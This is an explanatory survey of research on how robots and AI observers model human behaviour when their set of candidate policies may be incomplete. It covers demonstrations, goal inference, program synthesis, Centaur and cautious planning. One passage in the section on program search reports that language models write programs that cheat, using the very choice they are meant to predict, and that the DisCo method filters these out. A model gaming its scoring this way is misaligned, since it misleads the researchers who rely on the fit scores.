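Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, apply this to a robot arm that learns how someone wants it to carry a cup. The robot describes each possible objective by a list of weights θ, which say how much the person cares about features such as the distance to the table. It infers θ and β together, using the Boltzmann formula for whole movements:

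P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · C(x, θ))

Here x is the movement the person demonstrates, and C is its cost under θ. Choices determine only the product of β and the weights. Bobu and colleagues therefore fix the length of the weight vector so that the robot can compare β across objectives.

Suppose only three movements are possible, and the robot thinks the person is equally likely to want to keep the cup low over the table or away from a laptop. The table below compares a robot that fixes β at 10 with one that starts by treating β values of 0.1, 1 and 10 as equally likely.

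| Movement the person shows | Cost for the table objective | Cost for the laptop objective | P(table), β fixed | P(table), β inferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low over the table | 0 | 2 | above 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Wide of the laptop | 2 | 0 | below 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Away from the person's body | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.53 |

In the last row, the person wants to avoid spilling coffee on their clothes, an objective the robot doesn't know. Their movement is a poor choice for both known objectives, but slightly less so for the table. The robot with a fixed β treats this small difference as almost conclusive. The other robot infers that β is low, which makes all the movements about equally probable under both objectives, so the demonstration barely changes its beliefs about the objective. However, it also learns more slowly from a clear demonstration.

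### Demonstrations and corrections from real people

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When people were asked to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right objective with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their bodies, which was not one of the three features, β was low and the robot did not favour any objective.

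The method failed when the starting position changed. Some people who were keeping the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop. The robot inferred with high confidence from such a demonstration that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took a path closer to the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot was less confident but still favoured the explanation that people cared about the laptop.

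A low β can also be a false alarm. In another test, people had to keep the cup close to the table, an objective that the robot's model did include. Under that model, the best movement drops straight to the table and then slides along it, but most people lowered the arm gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy and left the objective unclear. From all 12 demonstrations together, the robot inferred the right objective with a reasonably high β.

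People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves. Inferring θ and β together would take too long here, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient the push is:

β̂ = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the push, u* is the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ sets how much the person minds the effort. Suppose height is the only known feature, and a downward push of 3 units would have been enough to produce the observed change in height. If the person also pushes 1 unit sideways, the difference in brackets is 10 − 9 = 1. If they push 4 units sideways instead, it is 25 − 9 = 16, and the estimate of β is one sixteenth as large. The large sideways push suggests that they want something besides a lower arm.

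The robot converts this estimate into a probability that its features explain the push, and learns less from the push when that probability is lower. To calibrate the conversion, Bobu and colleagues told 12 more people what to correct and recorded their pushes. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot knew the relevant feature.

They then compared this robot with one that learned fully from every push, in a study with 12 participants. When people corrected a feature the robots had, the two did equally well. When people corrected a feature the robots lacked, such as the angle of the cup, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired movement. Participants also reported less unintended learning with that robot, but their ratings of how well the two robots understood or completed the task did not differ significantly. Neither robot could learn to hold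 the cup upright without a feature for its angle, but the one that estimated β did less damage to the rest of the movement.

Bobu and colleagues say the biggest limitation is that a robot can mistake a missing objective for slight noise. This mistake becomes more likely as the robot considers more objectives, since one of them will probably fit any single demonstration fairly well. More varied demonstrations help because a wrong objective is less likely to fit them all.

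The method also can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people make mistakes. If a commuter wants a short walk but takes the longer route out of habit, the app will estimate a low β. It might then wrongly treat the commuter's objective as missing from the ones it considers.

### Predicting where someone will walk

Bobu and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on drones that fly near people. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats β as the drone's confidence in its own model, rather than as a fact about how rational the person is. In that model, people walk straight to their goals. When β is high, the drone predicts a narrow path, and when β is low, it predicts that the person could go almost anywhere. The drone then plans a flight with an estimated collision probability of at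 most 1% at each point.

Confidence can fall quickly. Suppose a person is 10 metres from their goal and can take a one-metre step forwards, backwards, left or right. The drone considers two values of β, 10 and 0.05. A step to the left has a probability of about 0.00003 if β is 10 and 0.25 if β is 0.05, so a single sidestep multiplies the odds of low confidence by about 9,000. A forward step multiplies the odds of high confidence by only 3.8, so the person has to take seven to cancel the sidestep. The actual method uses about ten values of β and gradually gives older observations less weight so that confidence can recover sooner.

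Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people on 48 walks and replayed the walks to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive drone with drones that kept β at 10 or 0.05.

| What the person did | Distance kept from the person | Travel time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walked straight to a known goal | Similar for all three drones | Similar for all three drones |
| Went around a coffee spill the drone didn't know about | Adaptive drone usually kept further away | Adaptive drone was fastest |
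| Visited two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three drones | Adaptive drone was several seconds faster |

The method assumes that people won't react to the drone, and the people in the recordings couldn't. The method also needs only a rough prediction of where someone might go. A drone that loses confidence still has not detected the coffee on the floor, but a wide prediction that includes the person's path is enough to avoid a collision.

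### Using other people's choices to find a missing type

A low β or a failed test doesn't show what the person is doing instead. Economists can get a clue from other people in the same experiment. In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) asked 88 people to play 16 games with different partners and no feedback. Each player guesses a number within their own limits and earns more the closer that number is to their own target times their partner's guess.

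In one game, a player has limits of 100 and 500 and a target of 0.7, while their partner has limits of 100 and 900 and a target of 0.5. A level-1 player assumes the partner guesses at random, averaging 500, and so guesses 0.7 × 500 = 350. A level-2 player assumes the partner is at level 1 and will guess 0.5 × 300 = 150, and so guesses 0.7 × 150 = 105. A player who follows the game's equilibrium guesses 100. Costa-Gomes and Crawford considered seven types, including these three.

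The games separate the types unusually well. Of the 88 people, 43 made exactly the guess that one type predicts in at least 7 of the 16 games. Each game offered 200 to 800 whole numbers to choose from, so this could hardly happen by chance. The other 45 people were harder to classify. A standard statistical analysis still gave each of them a best-fitting type, but it could not reject random guessing for 10 of the 88 people.

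To check these labels, Costa-Gomes and Crawford turned each person's 16 guesses into an extra candidate, called a pseudotype. They then asked whether other people's pseudotypes explained a person's guesses better than the seven types did. This can reveal two kinds of problem:

- If several people make similar guesses, and each one's pseudotype fits the others better than their assigned types do, they may share a strategy that is missing from the list.
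- If a person's assigned type fits no better than chance would allow, the label is probably meaningless. With seven types and one pseudotype, the pseudotype would come first one time in eight by luck. A person's type should therefore lose to no more than about 11 of the 87 other pseudotypes.

The test found five small clusters containing 11 people. For another 15 people, 12 or more pseudotypes fit their guesses better than their assigned type did. After removing these and four more whose guesses looked random, Costa-Gomes and Crawford kept the labels of 58 people and left 30 unclassified. The number of people at level 1 fell from 43 to 27. They concluded that their list omitted no common type.

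A person's errors can also suggest what is missing from the observer's set of policies. Eight people seemed to follow the equilibrium, but in games where level-3 players (who assume their partner is at level 2) would guess differently, they departed from it 44 times, always in the direction of the level-3 guess. Random errors would have gone in both directions, so Costa-Gomes and Crawford suspect that many of these people used a mixture of the two strategies.

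Consistent behaviour that matches none of the types may also come from a simple rule of thumb. *Who is Strategic?*, a later experiment with twenty guessing games, examines whether people who play consistently have any beliefs about their opponent. People with such beliefs can adapt when they learn something about the opponent, but people following a fixed rule may not.

Pseudotypes work only if the observer has records of many people in the same situations, so a household robot with one user would need data from other homes. They also can't reveal a strategy that only one person uses, because nobody else's choices resemble it. Costa-Gomes and Crawford don't think such strategies are worth building a theory for, which is reasonable for economists who study populations. A person's unusual habits matter more for a robot that helps that person every day.

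## Can an observer learn or construct policies it was not given?

An observer can learn policies by copying recorded behaviour, or construct new candidate policies while it watches. Either method gives it a much wider policy set than a designer could write down. But choosing from a wider set takes more data or a stronger prior, and the set still lacks any policy that the method tends to miss.

### Behaviour cloning

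Behaviour cloning, which learns from recordings to predict a person's actions, picks a model's parameters θ to maximise

Σ ln π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where sᵢ is a recorded state and aᵢ is what the person did there. If the navigation app keeps a separate probability for each state, the best value is simply the observed frequency, so 8 left turns on 10 dry mornings give 0.8. A neural network also fills gaps between recorded states by treating similar states alike.

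Behavioral cloning assumes nothing about goals or rationality, so it copies a habit as easily as a sensible choice, but it needs a lot of data. Suppose an app predicts which way a person will turn at a junction on their morning walk. To estimate an 80% probability with a standard error of 5 percentage points, it needs to observe them there on about 64 dry mornings, and about as many wet ones if they behave differently in the rain. An app that assumes the person wants a short walk can predict their turn at a junction where it has never seen them.

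A clone's predictions may also be badly wrong in states far from anything in the recordings. If the city closes the river path, an app with a reward function can work out a new route. The clone has no example of this person facing a closed path, so it may keep predicting a left turn into the barrier.

Small errors add up when the observer predicts many steps ahead. If each prediction is correct 95% of the time and the errors are independent, ten in a row are all correct only about 60% of the time. After a wrong prediction, the clone may be predicting from a situation the person never gets into. Accumulated errors like these slowed the cloned *Minecraft* builders described earlier.

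### One learned policy for each goal

A clone doesn't reveal the person's goal. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) addresses this by learning a separate policy for each goal. In its example, a person leaves home for either a grocery to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the grocery take the same time, but the person nearly always picks the one that starts north, through a park.

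Suppose the person sets off east. An observer that assumes only efficient walking might give this move a probability of 0.5 under either goal, so it learns nothing about the goal. If the observer has learned from earlier walks that this person starts east on only 5% of grocery trips, the probability that the person is going to the workplace rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91.

GRAIL needs recordings of someone pursuing each candidate goal. It learns one policy per goal from these recordings, then picks the goal whose policy's actions have the smallest average squared difference from the newly observed actions. Elhadad and colleagues tried learning the policies with behaviour cloning, GAIL and AIRL. GAIL and AIRL train a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the recordings, and AIRL also learns a reward function.

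The baseline for the three versions of GRAIL was GRAQL, which uses reinforcement learning to find an efficient policy for each goal. The first test was a small grid with two goals and a simulated walker who, like the person in the example, had a favourite among equally short routes. From the first 20–40% of a walk, all three versions of GRAIL identified the goal every time, while GRAQL did about as well as guessing.

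The next table gives results for six goals in the same grid. The F1 score combines missed goals and false identifications into one number, where 1 is perfect. The inefficient walkers made needless turns before each move.

| Behaviour | Share of the walk seen | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inefficient | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Inefficient | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
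| Optimal | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Optimal | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Cloning did better than GRAQL when people walked inefficiently and worse when they walked optimally. In the second case, GRAQL's assumption that people walk optimally was correct, so it did not have to learn the behaviour from examples. Cloning had only seven examples per goal to learn from.

These conditions favour GRAIL because the same program produced the recordings and the test walks. Elhadad and colleagues used only simulated behaviour and never changed how the environment responds to actions. The list of goals is also fixed. If the person is going to a café that isn't on the list, GRAIL still picks the grocery or the workplace, and the observer would need a separate test to detect the poor fit.

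### Writing policies as programs

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang et al., 2025) starts from the observation that much everyday behaviour follows a script. An observer doesn't need to know where a pedestrian is going to predict that they will wait for the green light and then cross. The paper's method, ROTE, uses a language model to write such scripts as short Python programs. Because a program can keep track of what has already happened, a few lines can represent the commuter who alternates between the river and the market, which a fixed rate of left turns cannot do.

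The main steps are:

1. The observer gives the language model a record of recent situations and actions, typically 20 steps, and asks for a short program that would behave the same way. It collects 30 programs.
2. Each program gets a prior equal to the probability with which the language model produced its text.
3. The observer runs each program on the recorded situations. A program names one action at a time, and the observer gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε, a small error rate, equally among the others.
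4. The observer multiplies these probabilities together and by the prior, as in Bayes' rule.
5. If a program predicts none of the 20 actions correctly, or crashes, the observer asks for a replacement, at most twice.
6. To predict the next action, the programs vote, with their posteriors as weights.

In one example, a household robot picks up a toy. Some programs put toys away in the bedroom and others place them on chairs in the living room, so the prediction is uncertain. Once the robot puts the toy on a chair, the living-room programs get nearly all the weight.

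Because the error rate ε is above zero, one wrong prediction doesn't rule out an otherwise good program. If ε is 0.1 and there are six possible actions, a correct prediction contributes 0.9 to the likelihood and a wrong one 0.02. Each action that one program predicts correctly and a rival predicts wrongly therefore makes the first program 45 times as probable relative to that rival as it was before.

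The prior can matter just as much. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. If each extra token has a probability of 0.8, a program 50 tokens longer than another starts out about 70,000 times less probable. It needs three more correct predictions out of 20 to make up for this. Jha and colleagues intend this preference for short programs, because simple explanations tend to generalise better, and in their tests shorter programs tended to be more accurate.

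Strictly speaking, this is not a prior, because the language model is given the person's actions when it writes the program. The likelihood then counts the same actions again, so the final probabilities are probably more extreme than the evidence warrants.

### How well the programs predict

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid with walls and coloured blocks, where simulated agents followed ten hand-written scripts. Some patrolled the walls or moved in an L-shape, and others planned a path to pick up blocks. ROTE had no access to the scripts. In a second test, ten people acted out each script from a description, and ROTE had to predict their moves. In the third test, another language model controlled a robot assistant doing chores such as tidying toys in Partnr, a household simulator.

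The comparison included two other methods based on language models. AutoToM uses the model to propose what a person might believe and want, then calculates which action would follow. The second, simpler method prompts the model directly for the next action. The table gives each method's best accuracy with any of three language models.

| Whose actions | What to predict | AutoToM | Asking directly | ROTE | Random guess |
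| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted agents | Next ten actions | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| People acting out the scripts | Next ten actions | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Robot assistant in Partnr | Next tool | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

ROTE clearly outperformed the other two methods, which did no better than chance, but it predicted people correctly only a third of the time. AutoToM scored zero with two of the three language models, so it may not work with models this small (8 to 16 billion parameters). Its low scores therefore do not show that reasoning about goals is a bad way to predict people.

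ROTE also beat behaviour cloning in all three tests. In the grid, the behaviour-cloning model had trained on 900 recordings of the same ten scripts, while ROTE had only the 20 steps it had just observed. Jha and colleagues then moved a scripted agent to a new grid and reused the programs from the old one without updating their weights. ROTE's accuracy fell but was still higher than any other method's. Once the language model has written the programs, rerunning them is quick, even to predict many steps ahead.

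For comparison with ROTE, 25 people watched the same kind of recordings and predicted the next five moves. On average, ROTE was about as accurate as they were. It did better on repetitive scripts, such as going up if possible and otherwise down. People did much better on clockwise patrols and on scripts with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. They had seen three extra recordings of the same player, which may have helped.

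The researchers asked the players to follow scripts, which suits a method that looks for scripts. It is less certain how well ROTE would predict people who choose their own goals.

Jha and colleagues also varied how much structure they imposed on the programs. They either only suggested that the agent switches between a few internal states, defined those states explicitly, or required a full plan of states and transitions before any code. The strictest version predicted scripted agents about as well as the others did. The middle version predicted people best, though its lead in the ten-step predictions was smaller than the standard error. In Partnr, accuracy fell from 0.54 with the loosest version to 0.44 with the strictest. Summarising the observations in words before writing code reduced accuracy there to 0.16, probably because the summary left out details the program needed.

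ROTE predicts actions only, so even the right program doesn't show what the person wants.

### Small networks fitted to one person

Psychologists usually compare hand-made models of how people learn from rewards. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) replaced these with recurrent networks, which carry a few numbers forward from one choice to the next. In a hand-made model, the researcher decides what those numbers mean (the estimated value of each option, for example) and how a reward changes them, whereas a network learns both from the subject's choices.

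The networks for animals had only one to four units, yet they predicted the choices of monkeys, rats and mice better than more than 30 existing models. When Ji-An and colleagues simulated subjects who followed one of the existing models, the networks predicted their choices as well as the true model did. A tiny network can therefore represent the standard strategies to a good approximation, as well as others that nobody had written down. In one of these, the animal's tendency to repeat its last choice varied with its current preference.

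The networks get this breadth from having 4 to 40 times as many adjustable parameters as the simpler models, and fitting those parameters takes data. They needed 500 to 3,000 choices per subject before they outperformed the simpler models. The commuter, who makes one choice each morning, would need over eight years to make 3,000.

Ji-An and colleagues reduced the data needed from each subject by also using other subjects' choices. They trained a large network on all subjects' choices, then trained a tiny network for each subject to match the large network's probabilities. A 0.8 probability of going left is more informative than a record that the subject went left. For one mouse, the method cut the number of choices needed from 3,000 to 350.

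The same method worked for people in three tasks with roughly 900 to 2,000 participants, even though each person had made only 150 to 200 choices. The best networks for these participants had 5 to 20 units. For any one person, the other participants' data in effect provide a strong prior, which should help most if that person resembles them but could hide the person's habits if not.

### A model trained on 160 experiments

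In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) applied cloning on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all transcribed into text. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a person's next choice from a description of the experiment and the person's choices so far.

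The table shows how well it predicted people it had not trained on. The numbers are cross-entropies, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
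| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the first row, Centaur typically assigned the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. The other rows matter more for an observer with an incomplete list of policies, because they show that cloned behaviour can extend to settings where no behaviour was recorded. Centaur can do this, unlike an ordinary clone, because of the broad knowledge in its language model and the variety of experiments it was trained on.

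Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, question what these predictions prove, because a model can predict a person's next choice without behaving like a person over a whole experiment. In a task with two options, where the better one changes halfway through, a model that always gives a 0.98 probability to the person repeating their last choice will predict most people well, since they rarely switch. If the model made the choices itself, it would switch at random about once in 50 trials, regardless of the rewards.

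Namazova and colleagues found a milder version of this in Centaur. When it had to continue from its own choices, it responded only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, it did worse than a specialised model at both prediction and simulation.

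Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur continue from its own choices in the horizon task, and reported that its average score was close to people's (54.1 for Centaur and 52.8 for people). The results are compatible, because a model can match the human average without changing its choices over time as people do. Which test matters depends on how the observer uses the model. An app that sees every step a person takes can rely on one-step predictions, but a robot that plans ten moves ahead, or practises with simulated partners, needs a model that stays realistic when it continues from its own choices.

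Another worry is that Centaur relies on patterns in people's choices and uses little information about the task. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports tests with the instructions removed or replaced by an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models in all four tasks. It did better with the real instructions, so it uses them to some extent. But if it mainly learns whether someone tends to repeat or alternate, its predictions could fail when a new task requires different behaviour.

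Some critics object that Centaur has too few limits. O'Grady (2025) reports complaints that it can recall too many digits and react faster than humans can. A robot with such a model might expect its user to remember a long list of instructions after hearing it once. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) describes wildly implausible behaviour under absurd instructions. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur could probably fit almost any data with some regularity, including behaviour that no theory of the mind would allow, such as memories that become easier to recall over time.

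That argument applies more to the method than to the finished model. In one of the tests by Binz and colleagues, Centaur predicted people's choices in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%, so training on people had narrowed the range of behavior it predicts well. Still, nobody specified those limits. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly notes that, in a task that separates habit from planning, Centaur reproduces the human mix of the two without any explicit mechanism for planning.

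### The generator's habits

Programs are easier to inspect than a network with 70 billion parameters, and several groups now use language models to search for programs that describe human choices. In CogFunSearch (Castro et al., 2025), a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far, and the search keeps the programs that make the observed behaviour most probable.

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) introduces a successor called DisCo. In one learning task, the standard model explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad outcomes. DisCo found a better-fitting program in which people gradually forget the value of options they haven't chosen recently. The two explanations lead to different predictions, because people who forget in this way would be slower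 to return to an option the longer they had ignored it.

The search could begin with the standard model for each task or with a minimal program with almost no assumptions. The table shows how much the starting point affected the score. Lower scores are better, since the score falls with better fit and rises with extra parameters.

| Task | Standard model | Search starting from the standard model | Search starting from a minimal program |
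| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 255.2 | 221.3 | 240.5 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 74.5 | 70.6 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |

Starting the search from the standard model helped for planning, but for learning and memory it kept the search away from better programs. A designer who doesn't know whether this will help can run the search from several starting points.

Language models also write programs that score well by cheating. DisCo therefore rejects programs that use the choice they are supposed to predict or any later choice, and programs whose probabilities change between runs. Without these checks, up to 18% of the accepted programs gave inconsistent probabilities and up to 2.5% used the choice itself. On the planning task, one unchecked search reached a score of 140, while checked searches from the same starting point scored between 216 and 225.

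A generator's preferences can even be mistaken for facts about people. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to visual puzzles in which people infer a rule from examples. They had a language model make small edits to a program for the correct rule, and kept the edited programs that exactly reproduced a person's wrong answer. This explained about half of the wrong answers they considered.

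For the puzzles with hand-written solutions, the programs behind wrong answers were 19.1% shorter than the correct ones. The editing method could only shorten programs or leave their length unchanged, so LeGris and colleagues also ran it on correct answers, where it shortened the programs by 5.2%. Only the remaining 13.9 percentage points can count as evidence that people oversimplify. The other half of the wrong answers may come from rules that a few edits can't reach, or from no rule at all.

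ROTE's language models also got some policies wrong. One described a patrolling agent's path as essentially random exploration, and another attributed to a household robot a battery-charging routine it didn't have. Python can express any policy a computer can follow, but ROTE is unlikely to find the right one if its language model almost never writes it.

Suppose the model writes an adequate program for a person's habit with probability q on each attempt. The chance that at least one of n programs is adequate is

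1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a language model writes programs as candidate policies, and each independently has probability q of matching a person's habit, the chance that at least one of 30 programs matches is 96% when q is 0.1, 26% when q is 0.01 and 3% when q is 0.001. In the last case, the observer would need about 3,000 programs for a 95% chance. Using different language models or prompts may help more than generating more programs with the same one, since this can raise q for habits that the first model rarely produces.

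*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes a system with two sources of such habits. AI agents build theories of choice from experiments on 25 synthetic participants at a time, all simulated by Centaur. The theories can therefore reflect both Centaur's mistakes and the agents' own, so the researchers also checked them against ten experiments with real people.

An observer can still test generated policies for misfit, but it should do so on actions that the generator hasn't seen. A language model could write a program that lists the 20 actions in its prompt. That program would fit them perfectly but be useless for predicting the twenty-first. DisCo reduces this risk by fitting each program's parameters to the first half of a person's record and scoring its predictions on the second half.

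## What should an agent do while it is unsure that its set is adequate?

The agent should prefer actions that turn out acceptably under many policies, and it should keep collecting evidence that could show its set is wrong. Every way of doing this assumes something about the person, but some assume much less.

### Falling back on a cautious plan

If the tests in the previous section reject every candidate, the observer has no forecast it can trust, but it may still have to act. A worst-case plan needs no forecast. The observer chooses the probabilities p(a) of its own actions to maximise

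min Σ p(a) · U(a, b)

where the sum runs over the observer's actions a, the minimum is over everything the person could do, b, and U(a, b) is the resulting payoff.

For the self-driving car described earlier, merging was worth 1 if the other driver made room and −5 if not, and waiting was worth 0. If the car merges with probability p, the worst case is −5p. The plan with the best worst case is therefore never to merge, which keeps the car safe but may mean it never leaves its lane.

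A wrong guess by the navigation app does less harm. The app checks one route for closures each morning, and if it chooses the route by coin toss, it checks the right one half the time on average, whatever the commuter does. How much accuracy it gives up for this guarantee depends on the commuter. If the commuter turns left on 60% of mornings, always checking the river route would be right 60% of the time, and if the commuter strictly alternates, an app that followed the pattern would always be right.

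Planning for the worst case means treating the person as an opponent, which makes little sense for a robot that is helping them. Such a robot can let the person decide. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that sees which option a person chooses and can override that choice. If the robot always copies the person, it needs no model of them, but they do only as well as they would alone. The merging car can't do this, because the other driver can't choose for it.

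### Asking when the leading candidates disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, design an agent that gradually takes over a task from a person and asks for help when its best candidate policies disagree. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks the candidates by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that candidate and all those ranked above it.
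2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept candidate gives to that action.
3. It takes each action with this lowest probability. If the candidates disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the person to choose.

Only the choices the person makes update the posterior.

Suppose a car takes over the commuter's journey and should turn at the junction as they would. Policy A turns left with probability 0.8 and policy B with probability 0.4. The car turns left with probability 0.4, turns right with probability 0.2 and asks with probability 0.4. If α is 0.01, the car stops asking once the posterior probability of either policy falls below 0.01. If the commuter follows A, this takes about 15 answers.

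As long as the person's policy is among the kept candidates, the agent is never more likely than the person to choose a given action on its own, so it never does anything the person would never do. The person's policy stays among the kept candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is that policy's prior probability. In this example, the bound is 98% if the priors are equal.

The agent also asks less and less. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of actions, then

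E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

For the car, the right side of the bound is 120 million, while the actual sum is 2 or 3. The bound shows that asking eventually becomes rare, but it is useless for predicting how many questions a person will have to answer.

Earlier theory assumed that the agent could start again after each attempt. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. They also prove that if an event is extremely unlikely with the person in control, it remains unlikely with the agent in control, although their bound on this probability shrinks slowly.

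In a simulation of the method, a travel agent chooses which kind of restaurant to recommend to three fussy clients. The imitator considers about half a million policies. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 time steps, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

All these guarantees assume that the person's policy is one of the candidates. Cohen and colleagues write that ensuring this is often infeasible, and they leave approximately correct sets to future research.

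The rule can fail badly when the human's policy is outside the set. Suppose the commuter turns left 60% of the time, but the car's only candidates are 90% and 20%. With equal priors and α at 0.01, the car at first asks on 70% of trips. But as an earlier section showed, the posterior soon concentrates almost entirely on one of the two wrong policies. On average the car stops asking after nine or ten answers, and in more than 40% of cases it has then settled on the 20% policy. It never detects the error because it receives no further answers. A designer could prevent this by making the car ask on a small share of trips regardless of its posterior, and by using the answers to test whether the candidates fit.

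*On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (2022) covers agents that learn from a demonstrator whose policy may be outside their class. It proves that an agent that always follows a single policy from the class cannot, in general, guarantee that its average excess error over the best policy in the class shrinks to zero. The paper's remedy is to mix policies. For the commuter, the right mixture of the two wrong policies would match the true rate exactly. However, an agent that matches the best policy in its class may still do badly if every policy in the class is poor.

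### Acting so that the person reveals their goal

An agent can also arrange situations in which the person's next action will be informative. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, give a robot a bank of policies for each possible goal. To find the likelihood of an action under a goal, the robot averages over that goal's policies. It then measures how much the goals disagree about the person's next action in state s:

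M(s) = Σ D(π̄_g(· | s), π̄_g′(· | s))

Here π̄_g is the average policy for goal g, D measures the difference between two distributions, and the sum runs over all pairs of goals. States with a high M are called critical decision points. The robot looks several moves ahead and picks actions that lead towards such states while also advancing the task.

In a shared kitchen, for instance, the person may be making a salad or a stew. The robot fetches the ingredients that both dishes need, which helps in either case. Once these are on the table, the person has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which reveals the dish.

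Ghose and colleagues simulated this with 30 recipes averaging 18.7 steps. Their robot added 0.7 unnecessary steps per meal, compared with 7.0 for a robot that chose actions to change its beliefs as much as possible and 11.0 for one that inferred the goal without steering the person.

They also tested a competitive version, in which a robot plays hide-and-seek against a hider with a secret route. The robot briefly shows itself to drive the hider towards a decision point, then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes. With real robots, it caught the hider in 27 time steps on average. A robot that explored at random took 39 steps longer, and one that simply chased the hider took 24 steps longer.

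We can learn little from these results about how ordinary people would respond. The simulated people used policies from the bank, and one of the researchers played the human in the tests with real robots. Ghose and colleagues also assume that people act rationally, make no mistakes and never change their goal during the task.

They did not test anyone whose policy was outside the bank, but Bayes' rule suggests that the robot could become confident in the wrong goal. Suppose that, according to the bank, 95% of people making a salad put the kale in the bowl and 95% of people making a stew put it in the pan. If someone who likes wilted kale in their salad puts it in the pan, a robot that started at even odds becomes 95% sure they are making a stew. At a less critical decision point, where 55% of stew makers and 45% of salad makers take the observed action, the robot would become only 55% sure.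 Steering people towards critical decision points therefore helps the robot learn faster when the bank is right, but also makes it go wrong faster when the bank is wrong.

### Training with many kinds of partner

A designer can prepare an agent for unfamiliar people by having it practise with many different partners. In fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, several agents first learn the task by playing with copies of themselves. The designer saves a version of each agent partway through training and another at the end, so that some of the saved versions are unskilled. A new agent then learns to work with all the saved versions.

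The robot cook in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* builds on such collections with a method called TALENTS. To track which of its clusters of learned strategies predicts the partner best, it uses a procedure called fixed share. If p_c(a) is the probability that cluster c gave to the partner's action, the weight of each cluster changes in two steps:

w′_c ∝ w_c · p_c(a)^η

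w_c ← (1 − s) · w′_c + s / K

The first step is Bayes' rule when η = 1 and a slower version of it when η is smaller. The second step spreads a share s of the weight evenly over all K clusters.

Suppose there are two clusters, "passes on the left" and "passes on the right", each of which gives its usual side a probability of 0.9. A partner passes on the left 20 times and then switches to the right. Starting from equal weights, Bayes' rule needs 21 passes on the right before it favours the second cluster. Fixed share with η = 1 and s = 0.1 needs two. The robot itself uses η = 0.2 and s = 0.4, so it spreads 40% of the weight evenly after every step.

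Even if no cluster contains the partner's policy, fixed share's total prediction loss is guaranteed to be not much worse than that of the best sequence of clusters chosen in hindsight, provided that the sequence changes only a few times. The paper concludes that with a truly new partner, the robot will do no worse than the best response to the most similar strategy from training. That goes too far, because the guarantee covers predictions, not team scores, and two partners can behave similarly most of the time but need different help.

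The next table shows how the three robots scored with simulated partners they had not trained with. All three learned from the same 24 agents, which had been rewarded or penalised for particular chores, such as washing plates.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | Generated partners without clusters | Trained directly with the 24 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
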